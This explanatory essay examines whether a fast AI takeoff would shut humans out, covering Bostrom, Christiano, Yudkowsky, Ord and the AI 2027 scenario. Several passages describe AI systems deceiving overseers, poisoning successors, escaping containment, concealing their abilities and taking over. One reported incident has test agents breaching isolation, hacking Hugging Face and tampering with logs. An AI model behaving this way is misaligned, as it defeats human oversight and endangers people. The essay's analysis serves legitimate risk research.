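# Would a fast AI takeoff leave humans no part in the outcome?

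## What the claim says and what it assumes

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers' estimates of how long one would last range from minutes to centuries. The length matters because people need time to notice a danger, decide what to do and carry it out. According to the argument, if a takeoff went wrong faster than that, a catastrophe would become unstoppable before anyone could influence it.

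The worry is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. If each round makes the next one quicker or more productive, progress could accelerate sharply. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need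 to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the idea's most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a runaway "beyond any hope of control" that might happen almost instantly.

Good's argument only works if the process repeats, with one machine building a second and the second building a third. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for how long each round takes. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion in Ord's sense of the term, which is broad enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

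In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says the takeoff starts when a machine matches a representative adult with ordinary access to information and tools. It ends when a machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. In between, the system may pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work.

Many tools help their makers improve them without coming close to a crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of Google. If the company makes searching 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save about 0.05% of their time. This self-improvement loop is very weak, because the next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast.

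Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough to try one approach after another, train new experts, mount campaigns and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which gives people some chance to respond, but only with the institutions and security systems they already have. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and Bostrom writes that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

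The labels are not standard. Bostrom himself extends "fast" to include weeks in his next chapter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead measures takeoff by economic growth. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff that is slow by his definition could easily be moderate by Bostrom's.

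### What counts as taking part

Humans take part in the outcome only if they make decisions that change it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that oversight isn't real unless the human reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to step in, and a means of changing what happens. A reviewer's approval is largely a formality without these.

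That leaves open who has to make the decisions, and when. On the least demanding reading, humans take part if any human makes a decision that changes the result. An engineer who halts a training run would qualify, and so would a head of state. Bostrom allows for something like this at the slowest end of a fast takeoff, where there might be time for an action comparable to opening the "nuclear suitcase", provided it was elementary or planned in advance. In a moderate takeoff, a small group of insiders might make the decisions without the rest of the world knowing, as in a covert military programme.

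A stricter standard for human involvement would also require governments and the public to make decisions that affect the outcome. That standard could go unmet even if insiders still had plenty of influence. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or weeks inside the laboratories, before much of it reaches the wider economy. Laboratory staff could then be making consequential choices every day without ministers or voters knowing that there were decisions to make.

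Humans might still shape the outcome, but only through choices they made before the takeoff. Vinge thought that competition made the runaway unavoidable if it was technically possible, but also wrote that "we are the initiators" and can set the initial conditions, just as small things trigger even the largest avalanche. Vinge added that it may not be clear what the right nudge is. Bostrom similarly thought that in a fast takeoff, humanity's fate would essentially depend on preparations already in place. Those preparations would matter least in a slow takeoff, because people would find better solutions along the way that made most of them obsolete.

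If choices made before the takeoff count, humans almost always have a part in the outcome, since people build the first systems. So two writers could agree on every fact about a takeoff, yet one could conclude that humans had no part in the outcome and the other that humans decided it entirely, because they are considering choices made at different times.

### The four premises

The full claim is that a fast takeoff leaves humans no part in the outcome and that disaster follows. It combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and stating them requires two more terms. The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. The window is the time between the first clear warning and that point.

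1. The self-improvement loop runs fast.
2. The window is shorter than the response time, meaning the time people need to notice the danger, decide what to do and carry it out.
3. Nothing prepared beforehand, such as an automatic brake or an agreed emergency plan, is enough to make up for the missing time.
4. The resulting systems are misaligned, which is to say that their aims conflict with what their developers or users intend, or else they serve harmful ends.

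Premises 1 to 3 imply exclusion, meaning that no human decision during the takeoff changes the result. They leave open whether that result is good, and the conclusion that it is catastrophic also requires premise 4.

The claim that a takeoff would be fast combines several claims. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the claims that AI can assist AI research, that better AI then assists it more, and that the process can sustain itself with little human direction. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. For example, an AI system might write code in a tenth of the time, but the whole development cycle could take about as long as before if experiments still have to wait for scarce computing power. Bostrom expected a takeoff, if one came, to be explosive, mainly because more effort would go into improving machines at a stage when they might be getting easier to improve. *Superintelligence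 6* reconstructs his argument in ten steps, some of which his book leaves unstated, and the reconstruction's author doubts that the argument holds.

Even a very fast loop does not guarantee a short window, because the first clear warning may come well before the takeoff begins. Bostrom notes that an outsider who believed a project was close to success could intervene before the takeoff started. A three-day takeoff that everybody saw coming for two years has a window of about two years. A takeoff that lasted for years could also leave hardly any window, if the signs stayed ambiguous until the end.

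Finally, preparations made before a takeoff can substitute for deliberation during it. The restrictions Ord lists include limits on how much capability may rise per month and enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels. If such rules were in force and worked, they would constrain a takeoff whether or not anyone had time to think. According to premise 3, nothing of this kind would be enough. That is a strong claim, and the length of the takeoff alone cannot establish it.

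### The timing condition

Premise 2 is the one that can go into a formula. Speed shuts people out if

window < time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory's test results contain the first clear warning that a system is dangerous, and the window for a response is the four months before the system has spread too widely for anyone to recall it. The government needs one month to notice what the results mean, three to decide on a response and two to carry it out. That takes six months, so the response comes two months too late.

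Suppose the government had agreed in advance what it would do in such a case, so that deciding takes two weeks instead of three months. The total falls to three and a half months, and the government acts with about two weeks to spare, even though the AI system is as fast as before. Premises 2 and 3 are hard to assess separately because much advance preparation works by shortening one of the three times on the right-hand side.

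The answer also depends on whose response time is counted. In the same invented case, the laboratory's own staff might need a week to notice, a week to decide and a week to act, which fits easily within the window. A government could therefore have too little time to respond while the laboratory has enough, so anyone who claims there was no time to respond should say who they mean. The months used above are invented and are not evidence about real response times, which are an empirical matter.

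Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. It could also lead to larger jumps between released models. People would then lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, which are one of the more obvious sources of a clear warning.

Sienicki and Sienicki state a related inequality:

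τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>

The left side is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems. The right side is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. The window sets a single deadline, whereas this comparison applies again to every new version. A response that takes longer than the interval does not show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can postpone deployment until the response is ready. It also does not show that control is slipping overall, which depends on how large each change is and how much margin the safeguards had to begin with. A company could fall behind on a dozen small updates and still be safe, then have its safeguards fail after one large update.

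Postponing a release helps less, though, if the danger arises before release. A company that uses a system for its own AI research can keep using it to develop more capable systems while the public version is delayed.

### From exclusion to catastrophe

If premises 1 to 3 all hold, humans have no part in the outcome, but the outcome could still be excellent. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled those problems, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

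A few years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pictured medicine making giant strides every month while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". People would still be in charge, however, since Good wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good saw the explosion at least partly as a way to save humanity.

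Premise 4 therefore needs its own support, and it covers two different situations. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misalignment from harmful human use, in which a system may accurately follow the instructions of someone who means harm. This distinction also matters for exclusion, because if a dictator directs the takeoff, the claim that no human takes part is false, even though everyone else has lost their say. Bostrom allows for this possibility, since the single power that might emerge on top could be a democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI.

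The premises partly depend on one another. A fast loop that runs mostly on AI labour lets one misaligned system deliberately corrupt all its successors, another danger that Ord lists. But any work to make the first systems trustworthy is a form of preparation. If it succeeded, humans would have shaped the outcome through their earlier choices, even if they only watched the takeoff.

Whether the result is good or bad may also depend on more than alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues against the "all or nothing" view that humanity either fails at alignment and loses power for good, or succeeds and lets AI solve everything else. The intelligence explosion it describes goes beyond faster AI research to compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months, and preparing for it means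 preparing for a range of challenges.

A catastrophe does not require a fast takeoff, since a society could have decades to respond and still respond badly. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither recursive improvement nor acceleration is necessary or sufficient for an existential catastrophe, and they point out that people can lack adequate control over a system that is not accelerating.

Their definitions make it harder to separate exclusion from catastrophe. They count permanent human disempowerment as an existential outcome, even if people survive and prosper. Disempowerment here means that humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. Exclusion during a takeoff does not by itself meet this definition, because a system that did what people wanted could hand decisions back to them afterwards. If it never did, and nobody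 could make it, the exclusion would count as a catastrophe, even if the system looked after everyone well.

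## The case that speed leaves humans no part

Bostrom's argument for a rapid takeoff starts from an equation in the fourth chapter of his book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system smarter, weighted by how skilful that effort is. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities behave once a machine reaches human level.

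Bostrom expects effort to rise in two stages. First, a machine with human-level abilities attracts interest and investment, so more people work on improving it. After the crossover, the machine does most of that work itself, and anything that makes it smarter also makes it better at that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people supply 100 units of effort and the AI supplies 10. Doubling the AI's productivity raises total effort from 110 to 120, or about 9%. Later, when the AI supplies 900 units and people still supply 100, doubling its productivity raises the total from 1,000 to 1,900, or 90%.

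Automating AI research could greatly increase the effort that goes into it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

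More effort would not speed up progress if recalcitrance rose just as fast, and in some fields it does rise. People put vast effort into running organisations better, for example, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Bostrom gives several reasons why AI might be different. If programmers lacked only one key insight, finding it might let the AI "leapfrog from below to radically above human level". A machine that could read very fast might absorb much of what humanity has written, and its owners could buy it more hardware. People may also misjudge how far apart levels of intelligence are. Brundage explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) that Bostrom thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so an AI that seemed stupid for years could cross the human range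 quickly.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. He expects effort to grow as the takeoff proceeds unless people deliberately act to stop it.

A fast takeoff would leave little chance to deliberate because human institutions work in steps. Somebody has to notice an anomaly and persuade colleagues that it is real before officials can meet, argue and give orders. If the takeoff lasts a weekend, the system faces only the obstacles that already existed on Friday. Bostrom argues in his next chapter that a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale. People would then be unable to reverse the result, so their exclusion would outlast the takeoff.

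### Reinvested thinking and faster thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the same question as one about returns on investment. An AI can work on improving its own thinking, then use the improved thinking to make the next improvement. The process keeps going if each improvement leads to at least as much further improvement, and peters out if each leads to less.

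Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about these returns. Human brains are only a few times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do enormously more, which he takes as a sign that the returns to better cognition did not diminish steeply over that range. Our ancestors also couldn't reinvest their gains by redesigning their own brains, as an AI might be able to do. This evidence is quite indirect, since it concerns what brains of different sizes can do and is little help in estimating how many months a software improvement takes.

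Yudkowsky's simpler argument is about thinking speed. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and he asks whether anyone would still expect such minds to need eighteen months to produce the next generation of computer chips. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly answers that progress would soon be limited by processes slower than thought, such as building a chip factory.

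Kelly's objection is weaker against another consequence of thinking speed, which doesn't require self-improvement. If an AI system thought fifty times as fast as its overseers, it would have about a year of thinking time while a committee discussed it for a week. A misaligned system could spend that year preparing answers to every question the committee was likely to ask, even though the committee would formally be in charge throughout.

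### How speed could shut people out

Ord lists several dangers discussed earlier: safety research and deliberation fall behind capabilities, one misaligned system corrupts its successors, and society loses the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. Ord adds that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. If both projects moved ten times as fast as they do today, a rival still two months behind would lack 20 months of progress at today's pace.

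Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from advanced AI. The first is that AI capabilities could advance faster than society can steer them and adapt to them. People would have less time to agree to slow down or forgo a dangerous technology, and to build defences against it.

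How much speed matters depends on whether AI speeds up the defence as much as the threat. In cybersecurity it might, because attack and defence both happen largely on computers. Biology looks worse because, although AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Faster thinking may shorten those steps only a little.

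The second route is a loss of oversight and control. As AI systems do more of the research, people have fewer chances to spot problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. They could use other AI systems as overseers, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors, the corruption that Ord worries about, or escape the environments meant to contain them.

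Something like a breakout has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 internal agents to cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that current containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that speed leaves people no part in the outcome, since people discovered and investigated it.

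The third route is for some humans to exclude the rest. Checks on power, whether between states or between branches of a government, work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might strike first. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power. Somebody would still be making the decisions, so this route excludes humans only by the stricter standard of taking part.

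Chan and colleagues call all these effects uncertain. AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more warning. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could limit how quickly intelligence leads to new technology. AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions adapt. Chan and colleagues conclude that normal policymaking would be too slow, so governments should prepare beforehand. That fits premise 2 much better than premise 3, because there would be little point in preparing if no preparation could help.

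### Who decides in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed story of how humans might be excluded. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems increasingly do its research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and some humans stay in control.

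AI 2027 is a scenario, so it is not evidence that events would go this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they still chose what happens at each turn. They considered 2027 only the single most likely year, and later clarified that their median dates were somewhat later. The story is useful because it is specific enough for a reader to ask at each turn who decides and how long they have.

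The table below covers the period leading up to the split. Its second column gives the speed of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain as a multiple of the speed its researchers would reach without AI.

| 2027 | Pace | What people decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3× | Keep the new system, Agent-2, secret and use it for research | OpenBrain |
| February | 3× | Leave OpenBrain in private hands | The President, advised by technology executives |
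| August | 25× | Plan for an emergency shutdown, and put winning the race ahead of a treaty with China | The White House and a few officials |
| October | about 50× | Whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be misaligned | A committee of company and government representatives |

In January the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies know its full capabilities. By June most of the company's human researchers can't usefully contribute, and those who can are working around the clock to keep up. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that it is working against its makers. Legislators issue subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause.

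The safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4, but others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and very good at giving the committee the evidence it wants to see. In November the committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy. China, now frightened, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President turns them down.

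In the web version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. That is three to four months after the safety team's first serious evidence against Agent-4, and less than three months after the public learns that the system exists. Agent-5 hasn't physically overpowered anyone by then, and people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried, but they don't try because they trust it and have come to depend on it.

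In this ending, human leaders go on making formal decisions for more than two years after that, but nothing people do after 2027 changes the result. By mid-2028 the authorities accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends, and the collective of its copies has done about a century of thinking in half a year. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems propose a peace treaty that secretly serves their own aims, and both governments sign it. The AI that results from the treaty releases biological weapons in 2030.

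The slowdown ending begins with the same committee voting 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. This persuades the leadership to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can read its reasoning. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. The President responds in November by taking over most of the computing power of the five trailing American companies and giving it to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

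Humans have more say in this ending, but only a few of them do. An enlarged committee of ten to twenty company executives and government officials approves changes to the rules the AI follows. When voters ask in September 2028 who controls the AI, the Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow.

Even the committee's control depends largely on earlier work. By April 2028 the alignment researchers can't keep up with Safer-4, the first superintelligence, and they know they wouldn't discover a mistake until it was too late. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. Things go well because the researchers trained a predecessor correctly in January. In July the American and Chinese systems negotiate the terms of a treaty with each other, and Safer-4 reports the discussion honestly because it is aligned.

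The AI Futures Project prefers the vote to slow down, but it doesn't recommend either ending as a plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* revisits the assumption that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down, in a scenario where two American competitors are only a month behind. With rivals that close, a committee would find it hard to accept a delay of even a few weeks.

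The takeoff lasts about nine months, from the first system that can do all of OpenBrain's coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December, which makes it moderate in Bostrom's terms. The people in the story have more of a part than the argument implies, because one changed vote in October would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the decision. Speed affects the outcome, but so do secrecy, the race with China and the AI's skill at office politics.

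### Whether days or weeks are plausible

The claim that a takeoff could last days has attracted much stronger criticism than the claim that it could last months. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from 2018, argues that Bostrom's reasons are circular because each works only if some part of the process is already fast. If the human range of intelligence is narrow, for instance, an AI has less distance to cover, but it doesn't necessarily cover it quickly. An AI that could absorb a library in an afternoon would learn quickly once it existed, but the speed of a takeoff depends on how long it takes to get from one version of the AI to a better one.

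Readers of the essay disputed part of this. One replied that distance should matter, since a shorter distance usually takes less time to cross. That seems right, but it only supports "faster than you might expect", which is a much weaker claim than "within a week".

The untapped resources in Bostrom's argument have also turned out to matter less than it suggests. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* predicted that an AI would use up easy gains, such as reading the internet, on its way to human level. This has held for language models, which developers train on vast amounts of internet text from the start. The 2018 essay makes a similar argument about hardware, that developers of a promising system would already be running it on close to the best machines available. That argument is weaker now because, once training finishes, the developer can use the same machines to run huge numbers of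 copies as researchers, so research effort could still jump without new chips.

Other critics doubt that extra effort buys much speed. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, sees intelligence as a collection of many useful mental modules, with "no one place to improve it", so he can't see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace, who wrote *Superintelligence 6*, looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, and found that the money sped up technical progress surprisingly little. One industry is weak evidence, and AI is unusual because spending on it could produce better researchers, which spending on solar panels did not. Bengio suggested in 2015 that AI research might one day hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. Eleven years later he co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which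 finds a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion but calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

A system would also need time to turn intelligence into power. The 2018 essay points out that an AI seeking a decisive advantage would need experiments, prototypes, factories, energy, permits and lawyers, and that most of this takes years. A commenter replied that self-replicating technology could grow from a tiny sample in days, then switched to engineered viruses when others disputed the details. Viruses are the better example, for the reason Chan and colleagues give, but killing people with them wouldn't by itself supply an AI with the electricity and repairs it needs. An AI that depended on people for those would have a reason to wait.

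A takeoff within days has little support. Chan and colleagues note that a major training run can currently take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model more quickly. In their illustrative calculation, the pace of progress rises tenfold over about a year and a half after AI takes over all the research.

Defenders of the argument can drop the claim that a takeoff would take only days and still keep most of their conclusion. The timing condition only requires the window to be shorter than the response time. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and negotiators need three to conclude a treaty, a nine-month takeoff shuts them out about as thoroughly as a nine-hour one, unless they started early. This version is consistent with Bostrom's position, since his conclusion covers moderate takeoffs as well as fast ones. It also answers most of the objections above,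 which show that a takeoff would take longer than a week but not that it would take longer than concluding a treaty. The years needed to build factories don't necessarily give humans time to respond either. In *AI 2027*, for example, the point of no return comes before the robot factories exist.

A takeoff of nine months rather than nine hours changes what the argument can claim. Nobody can convene an inquiry in nine hours, but a company can halt a training run in an afternoon and a president can issue an order within days. Over nine months they would have many chances to intervene, provided they knew what was happening and hadn't already come to trust the system. They would be excluded only if something besides speed contributed, such as ambiguous evidence, fear of a rival or deception by the AI. Speed alone might be enough to exclude legislatures and voters, depending on how long they take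 to respond and how much of the nine months has passed before anyone tells them.

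## The case that change will be slow enough for humans to act

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a very powerful one that changes the world almost as much. If so, legislators and voters will already have seen AI transform the world and won't need anyone to tell them about a takeoff.

Other writers expect people to have time to act even if AI systems become brilliant within months, because those systems would still need experiments, factories, customers and permits before they could change much outside a data centre. This argument relies on the delay between capability and power, whereas Christiano's relies on the small steps between one AI system and the next.

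### Weaker systems come first

Christiano's case depends largely on what investors would fund. A crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and if the crude version is useful, somebody will sell it. Christiano argued that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could radically transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. By the same reasoning, he argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will exist before one that is great at it.

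Even a slow takeoff, by his definition, would be very fast by ordinary standards. World output would first have to double in four years, which would take growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate of about 3%.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about the essay, Christiano guesses that once AI output has caught up with human output, AI might take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. He says that after AI has doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would never total more than 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). Something, such as the time it takes to train a model, would break the pattern, but the sum shows how a takeoff without any sudden jump could be over in about a year.

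Christiano thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

History gives his test some support. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases came before 3000 BC, so growth has tended to pick up gradually. However, estimates of ancient output are very rough, and the record contains few big accelerations.

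Christiano took over this side of the argument from Robin Hanson, an economist who thinks intelligence is made up of many separate modules. When Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, he expected the first human-level machines to be uploaded human brains. That looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

Yudkowsky thinks events have refuted Hanson. DeepMind's program AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go, and the language model GPT-3 was far more general than Hanson's view seemed to allow. Christiano replied that Go was a special case, because few people had spent much on it before a large DeepMind team arrived. He expected far less room for surprise in an industry that had already invested trillions.

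Language models fit badly with Hanson's idea of separate modules, since a single model can write code, translate and solve mathematical problems. His expectation that no project would get far ahead of the rest has held up better so far. Christiano recently pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that these results came from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

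### Fast inside a company, slow outside it

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors, but he argues that a predecessor with 95% of the technology could have less than 10% of the impact. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

In his most precise example, a nuclear chain reaction, a tiny change in the design can make an enormous difference to the result. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001.

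The example of a nuclear chain reaction is good evidence that self-improvement could have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show that people would have no time to act once AI crossed it. Each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI improvement took three months, 10,000 rounds would take 2,500 years, and hardly anyone would notice growth by a factor of 1.001 per round. A takeoff would surprise people only if that factor quickly rose well above 1 or the rounds became much shorter.

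Christiano also rejects the lesson Yudkowsky draws from chimpanzee brains. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will make even weak systems as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't select humans for building spaceships either, yet a fairly small change to the brain gave them a huge range of new abilities.

Programming has gone more or less as Christiano predicted. In 2021 he called OpenAI's coding model Codex "still not useful" and expected a series of gradually better assistants that would greatly speed up coding before any takeover. Five years later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met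 that threshold.

But the economic boom that was supposed to come first hasn't arrived. Yudkowsky thought world output might stay on trend until the world abruptly ended, because he expected companies' prototypes to be much more advanced than anything they could sell, and expected regulation and bureaucracy to hold back whatever they did sell. For example, an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time, because design is no longer what delays vaccines.

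Economic output could give little warning even if nobody hid anything. The online post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. In the invented example below, AI output grows tenfold every year and the rest of the economy doesn't grow.

| Year | AI output | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 100.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 102 |
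| 2 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Total output grows by about 2% one year, 18% the next, and 150% the year after. It doubles within one year without first having doubled over four years, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. But AI output grows at the same rate throughout, so someone who watched only AI would see the change coming.

However, outsiders may not be able to watch AI closely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got an unusually close look inside a leading developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That reason is sensible, but the redactions still leave legislators relying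 on METR's summary.

Sales can also be a misleading measure of AI progress. In *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that AI progress had doubled. A politician who judged AI by the industry's sales would have concluded that progress was slowing.

An AI could also hide its own abilities. Yudkowsky imagines one that can conceal 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It behaves well because they would probably catch it if it didn't. A slightly better system that can conceal everything no longer has that reason to behave well. This small improvement in ability completely changes its behaviour, and the operators may have been reassured by how it behaved before.

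### From capability to power

Many people who expect very capable AI soon still doubt that it will transform the world quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. "Normal" technologies here include important ones such as electricity. Cotra and Narayanan discuss the speed limit idea in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

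Self-driving cars show how the limit works. Developers have to test a car on real roads so that it can meet unexpected situations, fail and learn from its failures. This takes time, and it takes longer if people refuse to be test subjects while developers fix the faults. Faster thinking doesn't remove either delay, because the car still has to encounter those situations before it can learn from them.

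The same difficulty could keep an intelligence explosion narrow. An AI company has plenty of data about AI research and can test new ideas on its own computers, so its systems might become superb at that work. It has much less data about running a chip factory or fighting a court case. If getting good at most jobs takes practice, AI systems would have to spread through the economy before they could master those jobs, and people would see this happening.

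Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a way to measure how much the physical world slows progress. Suppose that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

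Believers in a fast takeoff expect AI to become vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, while physical technology barely changes. After that, AI might need only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries. Believers in a slow takeoff also expect a powerful feedback loop, but think it has to include the factories, chips and machines AI depends on. Society would see physical changes earlier, though it would still go from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about existential risk expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science might make research modestly faster, or just keep it from slowing down.

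Ord's point that faster progress makes the same lead worth more applies to weapons too. If automated science produced three years of progress per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI would be about 18 months ahead in weapons technology. If it produced 1,000 years of progress, the country would be 500 years ahead. These rates are invented, and nobody knows which is more realistic, because no country has automated its science yet. Cotra uses the same idea to argue for slowing down, so that people have a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

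The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that AI self-improvement would run away, more because of weakness in the loop itself than because of limits from factories or laws. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop, in which AI helps to improve AI, would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. In the simplest model of a loop with a fifth of the necessary strength, each unit of progress from other sources leads to another fifth of a unit, then a twenty-fifth, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units. Progress would still depend on people, money and new chips.

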